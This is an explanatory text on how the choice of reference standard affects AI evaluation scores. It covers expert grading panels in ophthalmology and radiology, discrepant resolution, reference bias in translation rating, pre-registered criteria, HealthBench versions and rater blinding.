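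Three ophthalmologists from outside the panel graded the same photographs, and their majority grade caught 83.8% of the moderate-or-worse cases. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which this majority grade and the panel's consensus differed. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was disease or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Much of the value of discussion comes from correcting errors like these, since a colleague can point to the spot and the others can look again.

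The choice of reference also changed how much Google's AI model appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased photograph above a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.952 in the old model to 0.986 in the new one when measured against the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the consensus.

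The difference was larger for detecting any disease, including mild cases. Giving the model sharper images raised its AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. In the old low-resolution images, a microaneurysm could occupy one pixel or less. The majority had probably missed many microaneurysms, so detecting them did little to raise the model's score against the majority vote. A developer who had only the majority grades could have concluded that sharper images weren't worth using.

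In their discussions, the specialists partly created the standard as well as correcting individual oversights. They found that the official definitions left grey areas, such as whether numerous haemorrhages in a single photograph meant moderate or severe disease. They settled on narrower definitions, and many of their disagreements then disappeared. Some of the "missed" cases were plain oversights, but others may have become moderate only under rules that nobody had agreed on at the first grading. Krause and colleagues don't separate the two. The specialists themselves considered the final grading more precise than everyday clinical practice.

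Something similar happened with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Graders infer it from fatty deposits nearby, and the specialists used different rules for how near the deposits had to be. Krause and colleagues left the specialists' independent grades for this condition out of the analysis. Even the agreed rule allowed deposits twice as far from the centre in the photographs used to tune the model as in those used to test it.

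The figures for individual specialists probably overstate their accuracy, because the same three people made up the panel and each was scored against a verdict he or she had helped to reach. With only one panel, the experiment also can't show whether three other specialists would have reached the same consensus.

### Whether a second panel would reach the same verdict

Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this with two panels, each made up of three radiologists from a separate group. Both panels looked for six findings in 1,100 chest X-rays. The researchers combined each panel's independent readings by majority vote and also by a *maximum-sensitivity* rule, which counts a finding as present if any one reader reports it. Each panel then discussed its disagreements in writing for two rounds, and a majority vote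 settled whatever remained. The readers didn't know one another's identities, which was meant to keep any one of them from dominating the discussion.

The table shows how much the two groups agreed beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The first column compares one reader from each group, and the others compare whole panels.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one reader | After discussion |
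|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting beat single readers on every finding, but no method was best for all of them. Duggan and colleagues attribute this to differences in why readers disagree. Radiologists disagree about fractures mostly because some of them miss one, and they accept it once a colleague points it out. Counting a fracture as present if any reader reports it therefore works about as well as a discussion, with much less effort. With fluid in the lungs, readers see the same faint marks but use different thresholds for calling them abnormal. A vote helps little there, whereas a discussion can settle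 the threshold. With cloudy areas, readers disagree about what the cloudiness is, and discussion did no better than voting.

With AI text, a missing kidney warning is like a fracture, and it may be enough to count any one expert's objection. How many marks to deduct for the omission depends on the choice of threshold, which the panel would have to discuss or, better, find already set in the instructions.

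The experiment also showed that agreement within a panel guarantees little. The panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, yet on nodules the two panels agreed with each other slightly less after discussion than their majority votes had. (One panel had got into the habit of answering "maybe".) On one X-ray with a possible collapsed lung, both panels resolved their internal disagreement but reached opposite conclusions. An AI system's answer on that image would be scored right or wrong depending on which panel the researchers used. Duggan and colleagues couldn't say which panel was right because they had no CT scans to check against.

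### The same output scored against two references

A reference can also depend on a rule in the software that nobody thought of as a decision. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) examined a benchmark for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had independently marked nearly every text, and the benchmark shipped with a reference derived from their work. An expert reviewer had also marked a sample from scratch. As a result, 2,628 texts had two references, either of which a publisher could reasonably have adopted.

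They treated each annotator's markings as if they were a system's output and scored them against both references. The score was F1, which for this task is

F1 = 2m / (s + g)

where m is the number of passages marked identically in the output and the reference, s is the number marked in the output and g the number marked in the reference. If both mark ten passages and eight match, F1 is 16/20, or 80%. A match must be exact, so an annotator who includes the country code in a phone number gets no credit if the reference leaves it out.

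| Output | Shipped reference | Expert reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 |
| Annotator B | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 |

The outputs did not change, but A's score fell by 4.95 points and B's by 2.00, which erased A's lead. In Hindi, A went from leading by 3.97 points to trailing by 1.30, though the 1.30-point deficit was within the margin of error.

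The main cause was a default in the software. A third annotation pass was supposed to settle disagreements, but on 10.6% of the texts in the full benchmark, the annotators disagreed and no third pass took place. The software almost always kept A's version of these texts. No published description of the benchmark mentioned this. A simple comparison with the annotators' markings reveals the effect. The shipped reference was identical to A's markings on 83.4% of the audited texts and to B's on 76.1%, whereas the expert's reference matched each of them on about 70.5%.

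Scoring A against the shipped reference therefore partly meant comparing A's annotations with themselves. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at texts where the shipped reference copied neither annotator. A's lead on those texts was −0.09 points, as expected if copying had produced the lead. But only 135 texts qualified, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.52 to 4.51, so the researchers can't say how much of the shift would remain under a neutral rule. Nor do they know whether AI systems' scores would move as far as the annotators' did. The default would presumably favour any system that shared A's habits, such as including country codes.

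They propose that benchmark publishers report a *reference-sensitivity band* beside each score. To compute it, they swap one reference for another, measure how far the scores move, and take the upper end of the confidence interval for the largest movement. The band is 6.3 points using A and 3.4 using B, whose score the default reference inflated less. If a lead is smaller than the band, the choice of reference alone might shift scores by more than that lead.

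The band isn't a significance test. A two-point lead can be real if both systems' scores move together when the reference changes. How far the lead itself moves, here 2.95 points, is more useful for ranking systems, and Kulshreshtha and colleagues recommend publishing that too.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference

A short calculation shows why errors in a reference matter so much. Suppose every case has one of two labels, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". A system gives the correct label with probability a, and the reference is correct with probability r. The organisers give the system a point whenever its label matches the reference. With two labels this can happen in two ways: both are right, or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the first has probability ar and the second (1 − a)(1 − r), so

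measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If a system is right 95% of the time and the reference is right 90% of the time, the score is 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. A flawless system would score only 90%. Errors in the reference also shrink the differences between systems. Rearranging the formula gives (1 − r) + (2r − 1)a, so with r = 0.9 each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. Systems with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%.

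Under independence, at least, the better system still comes out ahead. That protection disappears when a system and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. Let b be the share of cases on which both are wrong. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + 2b

If a system makes five errors in 100 cases and the reference makes ten, the system scores 85% when none of the errors coincide. It scores 95% when all five of its errors fall on cases that the reference also has wrong. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025) calculates best and worst cases of this kind for diagnostic models scored against labels that a language model produced. A system that copies the reference makes the same ten errors but scores 100%, which is higher than the system with only five errors can score.

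Few systems copy a reference outright, but many learn from labels produced by the people who wrote the reference, or by people with the same training. If those people tend to make the same error, a model may well learn it and score higher as a result, while a model that avoids the error loses points.

Overall accuracy can also hide a large distortion when the target is rare. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives formulas for references that combine two tests, including those where a patient counts as ill if either test is positive. This rule is the two-reader version of the maximum-sensitivity rule for X-rays.

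In a hypothetical screening programme, 500 of 10,000 patients have a disease. Two readers each catch 75% of the ill patients and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy ones, with independent errors. The reference standard counts anyone flagged by either reader as a case, which gives 469 ill patients and 189 healthy ones, or 658 cases in total. An AI system that catches 95% of ill patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would flag 445 of the 469 and 9 of the 189. Its measured sensitivity, the share of the reference's cases that it catches, is 454/658, or 69%. This is well below the true 95% mainly because the reference counts the readers' false alarms as disease.

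### Adjudicating only the disagreements

Expert panels are expensive, so researchers often try to use them sparingly. One way is to compare the AI with an ordinary human reader, accept their shared answer when they agree, and send only the disagreements to the panel. Statisticians call this *discrepant resolution*. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) describes it as the traditional remedy for a reference known to contain errors.

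The trouble is that the AI and the human can agree and both be wrong. Assume that the panel never errs. The AI then gets a point for every case it has right, and also for every case on which it and the human make the same mistake, because nobody checks those. With two labels,

measured accuracy = a + b

where b is again the share of cases on which both are wrong. The human's score rises by the same amount. Their order survives, but both look better than they are.

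A worked example in the FDA guidance has this result. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A resolver settles the nine disagreements, eight of them in the new test's favour, which raises the apparent agreement to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But when the reference standard covers all 220 patients, it shows that both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they had agreed on. The new test was therefore right on 212, or 96.4%, which is 3.2 points below the apparent agreement. The FDA points out that even resolving the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, since cases can only move from disagreement to agreement. It advises companies not to report figures obtained this way.

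Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, measured the effect in Thailand's national screening programme. They compared Google's retina model with the programme's 13 regular graders on 25,326 of its photographs. Retina specialists adjudicated a photograph if the model and the grader disagreed and at least one of them had graded the retinopathy moderate or worse. Two specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments, and if they still differed after three turns each, a senior specialist decided. When the model and the grader agreed, the researchers used their shared grade as the reference.

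Against this reference, the model caught 96.8% of moderate-or-worse cases and the graders caught 73.4%. The researchers suspected that both figures were too high. They had also given the specialists a random 5% of the photographs on which the model and the grader agreed, and the specialists confirmed the agreed verdict 96.2% of the time. Extrapolating from this sample to all the unchecked photographs, the researchers estimated that the model caught 86.2% of cases and the graders 61.1%.

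An error rate of under 4% can lower sensitivity by ten points because most of the photographs show no serious disease. Suppose a model catches 97 of 100 known cases, and a panel then finds 12 more among the thousands of photographs that both the model and the grader had judged free of serious disease. The model's sensitivity falls from 97% to 87% (97/112).

The model's lead over the graders in Thailand hardly changed, from 23 points to 25, so the conclusion that it catches more disease still holds. But a health ministry relying on the unadjusted figures would expect the model to miss about 3% of cases, when the better estimate is 14%. The adjusted estimates are rough because they depend on about 50 photographs in the sample, each of which represents about 20 others. The paper's abstract gives only the unadjusted figures.

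When a full reference standard is impractical, the FDA also recommends checking a random sample of the agreements, as the Thai study did. The same precaution would make sense for chatbots. A specialist panel that reviews only the replies that physicians and the chatbot disagree about would not see the ibuprofen reply if a physician who didn't know the guideline had approved it.

### What researchers report about their references

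Ophthalmologists have had these results for years, but their practice still varies widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covered 36 AI products for analysing eye images that regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States had approved. The published studies used 167 datasets to measure diagnostic accuracy. Of these datasets, 17% had labels from one grader, 26% from two, and 25% from three or more. The studies didn't report the number of graders for the remaining third.

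Some research teams settled disagreements between graders by majority vote, some by discussion and some by asking a senior clinician. Some of the teams with a single grader adjudicated only the cases where that grader and the AI disagreed, a practice the FDA had warned against in 2007. Most studies named the graders' profession, but many described their experience only as "trained" or "expert". Two products with the same published accuracy may therefore have been tested against quite different standards, and a hospital often couldn't tell from the papers.

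The FDA guidance also defines a reference standard as the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition, and opinion in the field decides what qualifies. Anyone who compares a test with something weaker should report "agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, applies the same rule to AI and adds "accuracy" to the words to avoid. Under this rule, a chatbot that matches one physician's opinion 90% of the time has 90% agreement with that physician, which doesn't show that it is 90% accurate. If there is no accepted gold standard, Mermel would allow a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome.

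Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the current reporting rules for diagnostic AI in September 2025, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They extended an older checklist after consulting more than 240 people, and the new version has 40 items, 18 of them new or modified. Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* concern the reference standard. Researchers should say who annotated the data and what experience they had, describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, and justify choosing it over any alternatives. They should also state whether the people who set the reference standard had access to the AI's results, and how they handled indeterminate cases.

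STARD-AI covers tests that detect a condition, so it fits a retina model better than a chatbot that gives advice. For clinical studies of generative AI, the *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* includes items on how researchers generated their labels, including the annotation guidelines, the annotators' experience and the scores for agreement between them.

Reporting rules make a weak reference visible but don't improve it. A study could fully comply with STARD-AI using one inexperienced grader, as long as it reported this. No item in the checklist covers how much the result would change under another reasonable reference, which is the figure that Kulshreshtha and colleagues want published. Researchers who keep every expert's original verdict can calculate it without new annotation. In the ibuprofen study, it would show readers that the reply passed by two votes to one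 before the specialists discussed it and failed afterwards.

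## Showing raters a reference, and writing it before the outputs are seen

Suppose the specialists have reached a verdict on the ibuprofen reply, and the organisers have 2,000 other replies to score but can't afford specialists for all of them. They could spend less by having an expert write one good answer to each question and showing it to ordinary raters beside the chatbot's reply.

A reference answer can give raters knowledge they lack. A patient rating a chatbot's reply can read the kidney warning in a pharmacist's reference answer and see that the reply omits it. A reference answer can also make scores more consistent, because every rater compares the reply with the same text instead of their own idea of a good answer.

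The drawback is that the rater now also judges whether the reply resembles the pharmacist's. A reply that recommends a heat pack, which the pharmacist didn't think to mention, may lose marks even though the advice is sound. The problem grows as replies get longer. For *WHBench* (2026), a set of women's health questions for testing AI models, four to six experts independently answered each question. Their answers averaged 94 words, whereas models typically write 200 to 500. Much of a long reply is therefore missing from a short reference, so the reference can't help a lay rater judge whether that material is right.

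### Whether raters reward resemblance

Most of the evidence comes from machine translation, where organisers often can't find enough raters who read both languages. So they show an English speaker a human translation instead of the Chinese original and ask how much of its meaning the machine translation expresses. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, suspected that raters would favour outputs that happened to share the human translator's wording.

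Twenty English speakers gave scores from 1 to 5 to the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Four teams of professionals had each translated the sentences too, and each group of five raters saw a different team's translations. Another five raters, who could read Chinese, saw the original sentences instead.

The average scores with the four references were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. One machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it 3.4 on average when the reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.8 when the reference was "But you can't choose that." Raters who had seen the same reference also agreed slightly more, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.197, compared with 0.163 for raters who had seen different references. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias raters. They had chosen sentences where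 the output resembled some references much more than others, so the effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of sentences.

Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed the data and found that the original confidence intervals were too narrow, partly because they covered too small a share of the simulated results. When they recalculated the intervals in the standard way, those for the two agreement figures overlapped. They also dismissed the differences in average scores, because the four group averages spanned 0.76 points, while five raters who had seen the same reference differed by as much as 0.97.

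That last argument is weaker than it looks because it compares averages of five people with individuals. Five raters who span 0.97 points have a standard deviation of roughly 0.42, so an average of five such raters has a standard error of about 0.42/√5, or 0.19. If the reference made no difference, four such averages would typically span about 0.4 points. The observed span of 0.76 suggests that the reference did shift the scores, although with so few raters, one group may just have been harsher. Even if the reference did shift the scores, raters may not have been rewarding resemblance to it, since a reference that lowers all outputs' scores equally leaves their ranking unchanged.

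Ma and colleagues then ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation, working only from the original and the machine's version. The corrected text differs from the output only where the translator saw something wrong, so it gives raters little reason to mark an output down for unusual wording. Crowdworkers rated each output from 0 to 100 against this corrected version, and other ratings used an ordinary reference. If raters punished unfamiliar wording, good but unusual translations would score well against the corrected version and badly against the ordinary reference.

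Ratings against the reference mostly agreed with ratings against corrected versions of the translations. The correlation was 0.885 for 100 Chinese-to-English translations and 0.854 for 70 English-to-Spanish ones. BLEU, a software score that counts overlapping words, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the ratings against corrected versions. Two translations were exceptions, but not because of unusual wording. One had a faulty reference. In the other, the machine had translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both correct, but they don't mean the same thing.

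Ratings averaged over at least 15 people per output seem fairly robust to differences in the reference's wording, but they are not robust to a reference that is wrong or that picks one of several legitimate meanings. Correlations near 0.9 still leave room for small biases, which matter more than they did for the 2017 translations now that the best systems are close in quality.

The type of task probably matters too. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference helped AI judges on questions with a single answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, showing the judge the original article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Human raters may not behave the same way, but a rater who is shown a reference summary could treat every difference from it as a mistake.

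### Judging without the source text

Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, argue that raters can judge whether a translation preserves meaning only by checking it against the original text. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. A human translator may have to choose one reading, or may do so without noticing. A rater who sees only that translation as a reference could then mark down another translation for keeping the ambiguity, even though the original allows it.

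Some recent evidence suggests that raters can judge translations without the source or a reference. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators rate Portuguese machine translations of travel reviews and customer-support pages. The translators first read only the Portuguese. A week later, they rated the same texts with the English original beside them. For a single system, the average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the English and 3.8 with it. When the translators compared two systems, they favoured the same one both times. The researchers classified 98% of the reported errors as detectable from the Portuguese alone. In a text about the Great Wall of China, for instance, one system used three different Portuguese words for "wall", including the word for a wall inside a house.

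The averages hide some large differences, however. One translator marked six errors without the English and 17 with it. Because the round without the English always came first, the translators already knew about many errors when they started the second, which would make the two sets of results look more alike. Someone reading only the Portuguese may also be unable to tell that a fluent translation has omitted a sentence.

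### When the output is better than the reference

Judging outputs against a reference assumes that the reference is better than the outputs. In translation, this is no longer a safe assumption. In some of its campaigns, WMT has annotators mark the errors in every system's output and includes the human reference as if it were another system. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected these results for 2022 to 2024. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in the first two years, but in none of the three in 2024.

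| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 42% |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Across all three years, between 19% and 87% of the segments in a reference contained at least one marked error. Many of these errors were minor, and a reference with a high percentage could still rank above the machines. The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference, for example, ranked first of 13 with errors in 86% of its segments.

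A simple model shows what happens to a score based on closeness once outputs overtake the reference. Let q be the quality of an output and r the quality of the reference, both from 0 to 100, and let

closeness = 100 − |q − r|

If the reference has quality r = 90, an output of quality 90 scores 100, and outputs of quality 85 and 95 both score 95. Improving an output raises its score until it is as good as the reference, after which further improvement lowers the score. Real texts differ in more than one dimension, but when the score measures resemblance to the reference, no output can score higher than the reference itself, even if it is better.

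Errors in the reference can also change how systems rank. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with other names of the same kind, such as one painter with another, and then ranked nine translation systems with standard scoring software. The replacements reversed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs of systems. Human raters who saw only the altered reference would be no more able than the software to detect the wrong name.

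A less accurate reference can be more useful. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists paraphrase WMT's English-to-German references as freely as they could. Raters considered the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the ordinary references (81.8 out of 100, against 85.3). But BLEU's ranking of 22 systems matched human ratings a little better when it used the paraphrases (a rank correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.88). Translators and many machines tend to follow the word order of the source text, so BLEU gives those machines higher scores when it uses an ordinary reference.

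Health answers seem to have reached the same point. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians wrote their own answers to HealthBench conversations. In September 2024, physicians could improve the models' answers by editing them, while the answers they wrote unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, the newest models outscored the physicians. For the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus*, physicians answered 285 cases, and an independent group of physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. This is poor evidence that the advice was bad, because busy clinicians write briefly and long checklists reward coverage, but it does mean that one physician's answer is a poor upper limit for judging a chatbot.

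Organisers can check for the problem as WMT does, by putting the reference among the outputs without a label and having qualified raters judge it like the rest. If the reference doesn't rank first, organisers should stop treating resemblance to it as a sign of quality and use a list of criteria instead.

### Writing the reference first

Experts who read the outputs before writing the reference, whether it is an answer or a list of criteria, may be influenced by them. If four chatbots all leave out the kidney warning, the omission can start to look normal. An organiser who hopes one system will win could also favour it without noticing in many small decisions, such as which omissions count as serious.

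A *pre-registered reference* is a reference answer or set of criteria that its writers lock before anyone sees the outputs. Here is how the procedure could work for the woman's question about ibuprofen.

A pharmacist, a family doctor and a kidney specialist each answer her question alone, without using a chatbot. They compare their answers, settle their differences by a method they chose beforehand, and write down what raters should accept and reject.

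| Part of the file | What the experts write |
|---|---|
| Good answer | Avoid ibuprofen with these two drugs because the combination can injure the kidneys. Take paracetamol (acetaminophen) within the limit on the packet. |
| Acceptable alternatives | A heat pack and gentle movement, or asking a pharmacist before taking any painkiller |
| Critical errors | Approving ibuprofen or a related drug such as naproxen. Telling her to stop her blood-pressure tablets. |
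| Tie rule | If neither of two replies has a critical error, the one that names a safe painkiller wins. If both or neither do, record a tie. |

In the same file, the organisers specify who will rate the replies and how many raters each reply gets. They state which ratings they will exclude, for example those of anyone who fails two of five check questions. They also name the main result, here the share of replies without a critical error, and the statistical test they will use. Otherwise they could set the criteria in advance and still choose the analysis with the most favourable result later.

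They then compute a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma, and publish the hash with the date. The file can stay private until the study ends. They collect the chatbots' replies only after publishing the hash.

Suppose they collect 50 replies from each of two chatbots. Under the locked criteria, 45 of chatbot A's replies have no critical error (90%), compared with 42 of chatbot B's (84%). One rater then notices that six of A's otherwise acceptable replies tell the woman to take six grams of paracetamol a day, which is an overdose. Nobody had listed this as a critical error, so the experts add it, record the date and reason in a log, and have raters score all 100 replies again. Chatbot A falls to 39 (78%) and B stays at 42 (84%).

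The organisers should publish both results. The first is the one they committed to, and the second makes more medical sense. A hospital should act on the overdose regardless of what is in the locked file. But the claim that B is safer than A depends on a criterion someone wrote after reading A's mistakes, and nobody looked as hard for unlisted mistakes in B. A fresh set of replies would settle whether B is safer.

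*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) follows much of this procedure to test AI agents that search the medical literature. Its 65 questions come from recent Cochrane reviews, which systematically summarize clinical trials, and a script turned each review's findings into criteria. To find badly worded criteria without looking at real outputs, Gumus had an AI judge score an empty answer. On 14 of the first 30 questions, the judge penalized the empty answer as a refusal, so Gumus reworded the penalty.

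Before any physician gave input, Gumus froze 52 answers with hashes and fixed the plan for comparing the judge's verdicts with the physicians'. Physicians were still reviewing the criteria in late November 2026. Gumus will log every change they make and publish new scores in a revised version. Publishing scores under the draft criteria before the physicians' edits isn't ideal, but readers will be able to compare the two sets of scores.

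The systems must not have access to the reference either. When Gumus's agents could find and read the Cochrane review, their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. The averages were only 0.32 to 0.57 when the review was hidden and the search tools were limited to material published before the review's own search.

Commitments of this kind are valuable partly because they can be embarrassing to keep. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before their experiments with AI judges. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard set in advance. Without the written record, they could easily have reported only the 32. However, they kept their hashes in a private repository, which they acknowledge is weaker than public registration because outsiders can't check the dates.

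### HealthBench's criteria

It is unclear whether HealthBench's criteria count as pre-registered. *ClinConsensus*, which compares the benchmark in detail, reports how many physicians wrote the criteria and how the scoring works, but not whether those physicians had already seen models' answers to the conversations. Criteria written after seeing answers may reflect the strengths and mistakes of those particular models, while criteria written beforehand are closer to an independent standard but may miss errors that only a machine would make.

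Either way, the criteria were written before later systems produced their outputs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied 41,180 of them to 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The physicians can't have tailored their criteria to these outputs, but they wrote them for chatbot conversations, and a search summary may reasonably serve a different purpose. The researchers ran a second analysis without the criteria about seeking care or referring people to it, which shows how far the result depends on them. Publishing criteria also has a drawback, since developers can train later models to satisfy them.

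Writing criteria in advance doesn't make physicians agree on whether an answer meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed verdicts on 34 widely shared criteria, known as the consensus criteria. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on whether a reply should have asked for more context, and was 26% on emergency referrals. Agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI uses as the grader.

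Some of the disagreement came from the questions. When a conversation lacked needed information or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. The odds were no higher than usual when the medical science itself was uncertain. Benchmark writers can therefore reduce disagreement a little by supplying missing details, such as the woman's other medicines, before they lock the file. These gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

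HealthBench also has several versions, and a model's score depends heavily on which one a developer reports. OpenAI published these percentages for two of its older models, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode and GPT-4o.

| Version | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 67.2 | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (challenging conversations) | 46.2 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria validated by at least two physicians) | 95.7 | 88.7 | 7.0 |

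GPT-4o looks nearly as good as its successor on the Consensus version but useless on the Hard version. A developer who chose the version after seeing the scores could support either impression, so a registration should name the version.

A newer benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, uses physicians' conversations with ChatGPT about their own work. At least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria for each example, in three phases. The developers also selected examples that were difficult for OpenAI's current models. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, but it may make OpenAI's models look worse, compared with other companies' models, than they would on a random sample.

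### Criteria that people discover by reading outputs

The best argument against locking criteria in advance is that people often don't know what they want until they see outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners using a tool for writing checks on language-model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. The researchers called this *criteria drift* and concluded that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging any outputs.

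If that is right, a locked file keeps the experts' omissions. The experts would have listed the paracetamol overdose, for example, had it occurred to them. The retina specialists in the Google study likewise found the grey areas in their definitions only when they discussed real photographs. Rubrics written in advance do miss errors in practice. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used medical rubrics to compare original answers with versions containing hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. On HealthBench, both versions more often received the same score on questions with fewer criteria. More criteria helped at first, but the benefit levelled off, because an extra criterion is useful only if it bears on the error.

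The usual solution is for experts to draft their criteria, apply them to a batch of pilot outputs, and revise them until new outputs stop prompting changes. They then lock the criteria and collect fresh outputs for the real comparison. *ClinConsensus* did something like this to decide how long its checklists should be. In a pilot batch, short lists missed essential content and long ones spread the score over trivial details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so the researchers set the number at 30 for every case.

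The size of the pilot determines which errors the experts are likely to meet. If a type of error occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance that a pilot of n independent outputs contains no example of it is

(1 − p)^n

A pilot of 50 outputs has a 36% chance of missing an error that occurs in 2% of outputs, and a pilot of 150 has a 5% chance. Rare but dangerous errors will still get through. The organisers can prepare for them by locking a procedure for judging errors that are not on the list, along with the list itself. For example, the file might count any other advice as a critical error if two pharmacists, working separately and without knowing which chatbot wrote it, consider it likely to cause serious harm. That rule would have caught the overdose without an amendment.

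A pilot should also include outputs from several developers' models, or the criteria will concentrate on one model's weaknesses. The same applies to choosing questions. After writing its criteria, *ClinConsensus* removed cases on which answers from DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored above 50% in aggregate. It then compared 11 models, including newer ones from those three families. The screening may have put those families at a disadvantage against the others.

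Locked criteria also become outdated, because new models make new kinds of mistakes. Organisers who revise the criteria for a new round need to keep the old outputs and rescore them under the new version. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model's higher score reflects better answers or easier criteria.

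## Blinding raters and randomising what they see

Once the criteria are fixed and the replies collected, the organisers of the ibuprofen study still have to decide what to tell the raters and in what order to show them the replies. Either choice can change the scores the same replies receive.

*Blinding* means hiding information that could sway raters. Organisers can hide one such fact and reveal another, so a study with "blind" raters may have prevented only one of the problems below.

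| Hidden from the rater | What may happen if she knows it |
|---|---|
| Whether a person or an AI wrote the reply | She distrusts chatbots and marks the reply down, or admires the technology and marks it up |
| Which model wrote it | She gives a famous model the benefit of the doubt |
| The study condition, such as whether the chatbot had the guideline | She looks harder for errors where she expects them |
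| Other raters' scores | She moves towards them, and the raters seem to agree more than they do |
| The hypothesis | She gives the organisers the result they seem to want |

### What a model's reputation does to its ratings

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of reputation by misinforming some people about the model they were using. They recruited 162 people online and gave each of them one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5, or one of three Anthropic Claude models of increasing capability. Before starting, each participant read a page that named a model and showed its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Within each company's range, each model was paired equally often with each name, so 54 participants read about the model they were going to use, 54 about a better one and 54 about a worse one.

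The participants then said how useful and easy to use they expected the model to be, and how intelligent it seemed.

| Model described on the page | Usefulness and ease (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the real one | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The real one | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Worse than the real one | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The top and bottom rows differed by 0.25 and 0.67 points, and both differences were statistically significant. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the ratings gives effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.43 and 0.66.

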